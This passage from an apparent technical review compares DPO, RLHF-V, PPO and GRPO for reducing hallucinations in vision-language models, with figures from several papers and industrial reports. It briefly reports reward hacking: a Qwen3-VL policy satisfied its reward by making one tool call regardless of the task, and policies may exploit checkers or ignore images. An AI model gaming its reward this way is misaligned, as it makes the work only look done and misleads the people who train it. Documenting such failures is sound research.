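| Bunny 3B | DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny 3B | mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 2.19 | 57% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
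| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

Bunny's descriptions became more accurate partly because they mentioned fewer of the objects in the picture. LLaVA's coverage of objects did not fall below its starting point, so its improvement on AMBER is more convincing.

Comparing answers across different images breaks a step in the derivation, because the term $\beta \log Z(I,x)$ depends on the image and no longer cancels. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, avoid the problem by comparing two answers under each of two similar images. With a photograph of an empty motorcycle, "nobody is riding it" should beat "a woman is riding it". With a similar photograph that does show a woman riding, the order should reverse. Each comparison uses only one image, so the term cancels, and the policy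 can't satisfy both comparisons by learning to prefer one wording.

Deng and colleagues instead put both images in the prompt and tell the model which one to answer about. They also measured the effect of the missing term: training on comparisons across images scored 1.97 points below plain DPO with artificially generated images and 0.56 points below it with lightly edited ones. Yet mDPO, which keeps the ordinary loss and the anchor alongside the image comparison, beat plain DPO in all four of their settings. The flaw in the theory therefore does not cancel the benefit of making the policy use the image.

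The training data can matter as much as the loss. Deng and colleagues built 19,453 examples by editing one detail of an image and rewriting the matching words of the answer. With LLaVA-OneVision, switching plain DPO to these examples added 1.1 points, while the best method trained on them beat plain DPO by only 0.7 points. With the weaker LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, the switch added almost nothing, and the best method beat plain DPO by 3 points.

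### Corrections instead of rankings

The best-known case for a direct method on images is *RLHF-V*, by Yu, Yao and colleagues, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024. Annotators rewrote the false parts of about 1,400 answers from Muffin, a vision-language model, instead of choosing between two answers. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each, most often to objects, positions and numbers. The corrected version became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one, so the two differ only where the original was wrong.

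The training is DPO with extra weight on the corrected tokens. An answer's log-probability becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t \in \text{unchanged}} \log \pi(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t \in \text{corrected}} \log \pi(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 5. If 5 tokens out of 60 are corrections, they carry 25/80, or 31%, of the weight, instead of 8%. Training took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

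People then marked hallucinations in answers to 146 questions. The share of answers with an invented or wrong object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, a relative drop of 34.8%. The share with a hallucination of any kind fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a smaller relative drop.

| Model | Object hallucinations | Hallucinations of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin, the starting model | 33.6% | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuned on human-labelled questions only | 34.3% | 65.1% |
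| Plain DPO on the corrections | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| RLHF-V, with weighted tokens | 21.9% | 55.5% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 37.7% | 72.6% |

Plain DPO reached the same object hallucination rate, so the token weighting contributed nothing to the 34.8%. The weighting's two-point advantage across all hallucination types amounts to about three answers. Half of the overall improvement came from fine-tuning on VQAv2, an existing set of human-labelled questions, before the model learned from any corrections, but the corrections account for the drop in object hallucinations.

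RLHF-V, trained with DPO, hallucinated much less than LLaVA-RLHF, trained with PPO, and used about a seventh as many labelled examples. LLaVA-RLHF scored much higher on LLaVA-Bench's complex reasoning questions, at 111.4 against 91.6. These results do not show whether DPO or PPO is better, because the systems also differ in their image encoders, language models, fine-tuning data and annotation tasks, and RLHF-V takes larger images.

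Yu and colleagues ran a closer test by keeping their own training method and changing only the dataset. Muffin hallucinated about as often when trained on 200 corrections as on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons. This supports using corrections over rankings, but the datasets also differed in another way, since the corrections were made to Muffin's own answers while the rankings compared another model's. Writing a correction also probably takes longer than picking an answer, so corrections reduce labour by less than they reduce the number of examples.

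### PPO and DPO on the same data

A fair comparison of PPO and DPO gives both methods the same starting model and the same preference data. Such comparisons on text models have given conflicting results. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues also describe DPO as often matching or exceeding reinforcement learning, with fewer resources and more stable training.

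Two later studies favour PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), PPO scored 0.718, DPO 0.615 and the fine-tuned model 0.532 on a standard set of assistant conversations. Human judges preferred PPO's answers in 45 cases and DPO's in 29, with 26 ties. Repeating DPO in several rounds narrowed the gap to 38 for PPO and 33 for DPO. With only the helpfulness part of the training data, DPO dropped to 0.544, barely above the fine-tuned model, while PPO scored 0.602. This fits the idea that DPO's performance drops more than PPO's when the comparisons leave out answers that the policy might give.

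*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) also reports that PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset tested, the largest of which had about 61,000 examples. PPO's advantage was greatest in reasoning, coding and safety. The methods hardly differed in factual accuracy, which is the closest text equivalent to avoiding hallucinations about an image.

No published experiment appears to have trained the same vision-language model with both PPO and DPO on the same human comparisons. Results from text-only models suggest that well-run PPO can do better than DPO, but they give little reason to expect a large difference in hallucinations. They also can't show how often a visual reward model or DPO learns from the wording of responses alone and ignores the image. Both can do this, and nobody has measured which is affected more.

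### GRPO and answers that a program can check

GRPO has the policy answer each question several times and uses the group's average reward as the standard of comparison. For $G$ answers with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose the policy counts the limousines in a photograph ten times and gets four counts right. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong one gets −0.82. PPO's value model would have to learn to predict the 40% success rate, whereas GRPO measures it from the ten answers. The rest of GRPO's update uses PPO's clipped formula, usually with a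 KL penalty in the loss.

GRPO saves memory by dropping the value model, but generating several answers to each question takes time. As *ASTERISM* points out, GRPO also gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so it cannot locate an error within a description. And if all the answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

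Subtracting the group average also helps with a learned reward model, because it removes the arbitrary offset in each question's scores. Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier. If two answers score 1.20 and 1.21, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if one were clearly better, so tiny errors in the reward model can have a large effect on the update.

GRPO can be used with a learned reward model as well as with answers that a program can check. *What to Edit Next* (2026) trains Qwen3-VL-8B to suggest image edits, using GRPO against a learned model of users' clicks. It samples eight sets of suggestions at a time and uses a KL coefficient of 0.15. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps the KL penalty to stop the model from losing its general ability to understand images while it learns a new answer format.

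Most work with GRPO on images uses checkable answers, a setting called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This setting suits charts, counting and geometry because a short program can compare a number with the known solution. When the task is to locate an object, the program can measure how much the policy's box overlaps the correct one. The policy has no learned score to exploit, although it can still exploit a badly written checker.

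Open-ended description has no such solution. Hundreds of statements can be true of a street photograph, and two good descriptions may share few of them, so a program can't grade a description by comparing it with a reference text or a list of objects. A person or a learned model still has to judge whether each statement fits the picture.

A correct final answer also does not prove that the policy used the image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* reports that training without visual information still raised scores on benchmarks that included images. The gain was about half that of normal training for a 3-billion-parameter model and almost four-fifths for a 7-billion-parameter one. In another test, the questions never named the target, so the policy had to find it in the picture. Training with real images raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding targets from 42.5% to 87.5%,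 but training on grey images gave almost none of that gain. Questions for this kind of training therefore need the same image-removal check as preference data.

### Seed1.5-VL, a system that combines the methods

ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL uses both kinds of reward in a single PPO run. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* describes a 532-million-parameter image encoder and a language model that uses 20 billion parameters for each token.

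General prompts, such as requests for a description, go to a generative reward model. Human annotators compared several answers on a five-point scale and marked problems such as hallucinations, and ByteDance's team added artificial rankings for questions with known answers. The model takes two answers, in both orders, and predicts which is better. During PPO, one of the two is a reference answer, and the reward comes from the probability that the model assigns to its prediction. The team found this design more robust than a Bradley-Terry reward model.

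Verifiers score responses to prompts with checkable answers. The team collected over a million science and mathematics problems with images and turned multiple-choice questions into open ones so that the policy could not gain by guessing. They removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone or from a caption. They then sampled 16 answers to each remaining question and kept the questions that the fine-tuned model sometimes got right, but no more than 75% of the time. Other verifiers check object locations, visual puzzles and a spot-the-difference game with two pictures.

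Both sources give rewards between 0 and 1, so one value model, or critic, can serve all prompts. The critic starts from the reward model's weights and trains alone for 100 steps before the policy changes. The KL coefficient is 0.00001 for general prompts and 0 for those with checkable answers, where the team wanted the policy to explore freely.

Each round uses 4,096 answers and takes eight gradient steps of 512 answers, with a clipping range of 0.2. The policy answers each general prompt once and each checkable prompt four or eight times. With a value model, one answer is enough to calculate an advantage, which saves calls to the slower reward model.

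The policy writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the reward model receives only the final solution. The policy can therefore try different ways of reasoning, but a false statement about the image in that reasoning lowers the reward only if it makes the answer worse.

After each full run, the team collects the trained policy's correct answers to new, difficult questions and adds them to the supervised fine-tuning data for the next version. They had done this four times. Reinforcement learning took 60,000 GPU hours and the reward model another 24,000, compared with 1.3 million for pretraining. Seed1.5-VL achieved the best published result on 38 of 60 public benchmarks, but those results are for the whole system, so they do not show how much PPO or human feedback contributed.

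### What other large models disclose

Two later technical reports describe similar combinations of rewards used with different algorithms. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) covers Alibaba's models of up to 235 billion parameters, and *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) covers a 10-billion-parameter model.

| | Seed1.5-VL | Qwen3-VL | STEP3-VL-10B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO variant with a value model | SAPO | PPO with a value model |
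| Checkable answers | Verifiers | Rules and code execution | Distance and overlap measures, and a language model that checks answers |
| Open answers | Generative reward model | Judge models with a reference answer | Generative reward model, plus penalties |
| KL penalty | 0.00001 or 0 | None stated | None in the printed objective |

STEP3-VL-10B is the closest to LLaVA-RLHF. It uses PPO with the same γ = 1 and λ = 1, but on a much larger scale. The first 600 iterations use questions whose answers can be checked. Each iteration samples 16 answers to each of 512 questions, for a total of 4.9 million answers. Another 300 iterations train on open questions, with about 1.2 million answers. For these, the reward model compares each answer with one from a stronger model and reasons before it gives a score. Separate penalties discourage overconfident claims and mixed languages, and an invented citation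 sets the reward to zero.

The developers call this second stage RLHF, but they do not say how much of the reward model's training data came from people. GPT-OSS-120B, the language model that checks answers in the first stage, can reject faulty reasoning. But it does not take images, so it can't tell whether a statement in that reasoning matches the picture.

Qwen3-VL's training algorithm, SAPO, is similar to GRPO but reduces the influence of large probability changes gradually instead of cutting it off with a clip. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that SAPO beat two similar methods at equal compute, starting from an early Qwen3-VL checkpoint. Only one of the four tests, MathVision, involved images, and the comparison did not include PPO.

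Qwen3-VL's reward for open answers comes from general-purpose judge models, so people influence it only indirectly. In a version trained to use image tools, the policy learned to hack the reward by making a single tool call whatever the task, which was enough to satisfy the first two reward terms. The team added a third term that rewards using a suitable number of calls.

Developers have not settled on one algorithm. Nguyen and colleagues list Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-VL among the models trained with DPO, and Llama 4 as trained with a mix of DPO and reinforcement learning. All three teams in the table use a checker for problems with a known solution and a learned judge elsewhere. The other two teams may have used a KL penalty, but they don't report a coefficient, so outsiders can't reproduce the setting.

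### Matching the method to the task

For a team with a few thousand human comparisons and limited computing power, DPO is the sensible method to try first. It takes little more computing power than fine-tuning, and the same comparisons can train a reward model later. The team should include an anchor and train a second copy without images as a control. If the two copies score about the same, the team should try better pairs or a loss that compares images before switching algorithms. When annotators can spot errors reliably, it is worth testing whether having them correct answers works better than having them rank answers.

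If the main problem is misread charts or wrong counts, GRPO with a checker needs no preference labels and avoids the errors of a learned reward. The training questions should be ones the model sometimes gets right but cannot answer without the picture. This training is unlikely to teach the model to describe photographs faithfully, so descriptions need separate training and testing.

PPO is easiest to justify for open-ended answers, when the reward model already picks out the more accurate of the policy's own answers and the team has people to watch for exploitation of the reward model. Its value model also helps when each reward takes a lot of compute, because the policy needs to generate only one answer per question. GRPO with the same reward model is a reasonable alternative if memory is scarcer than generation time.

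Before a full PPO run, the team can run a short PPO trial, train a DPO model from the same starting point on the same comparisons, and have people judge the two models' answers at similar lengths. If PPO's answers are not more accurate, improving the comparisons or the reward model is a better use of the budget than training for longer.
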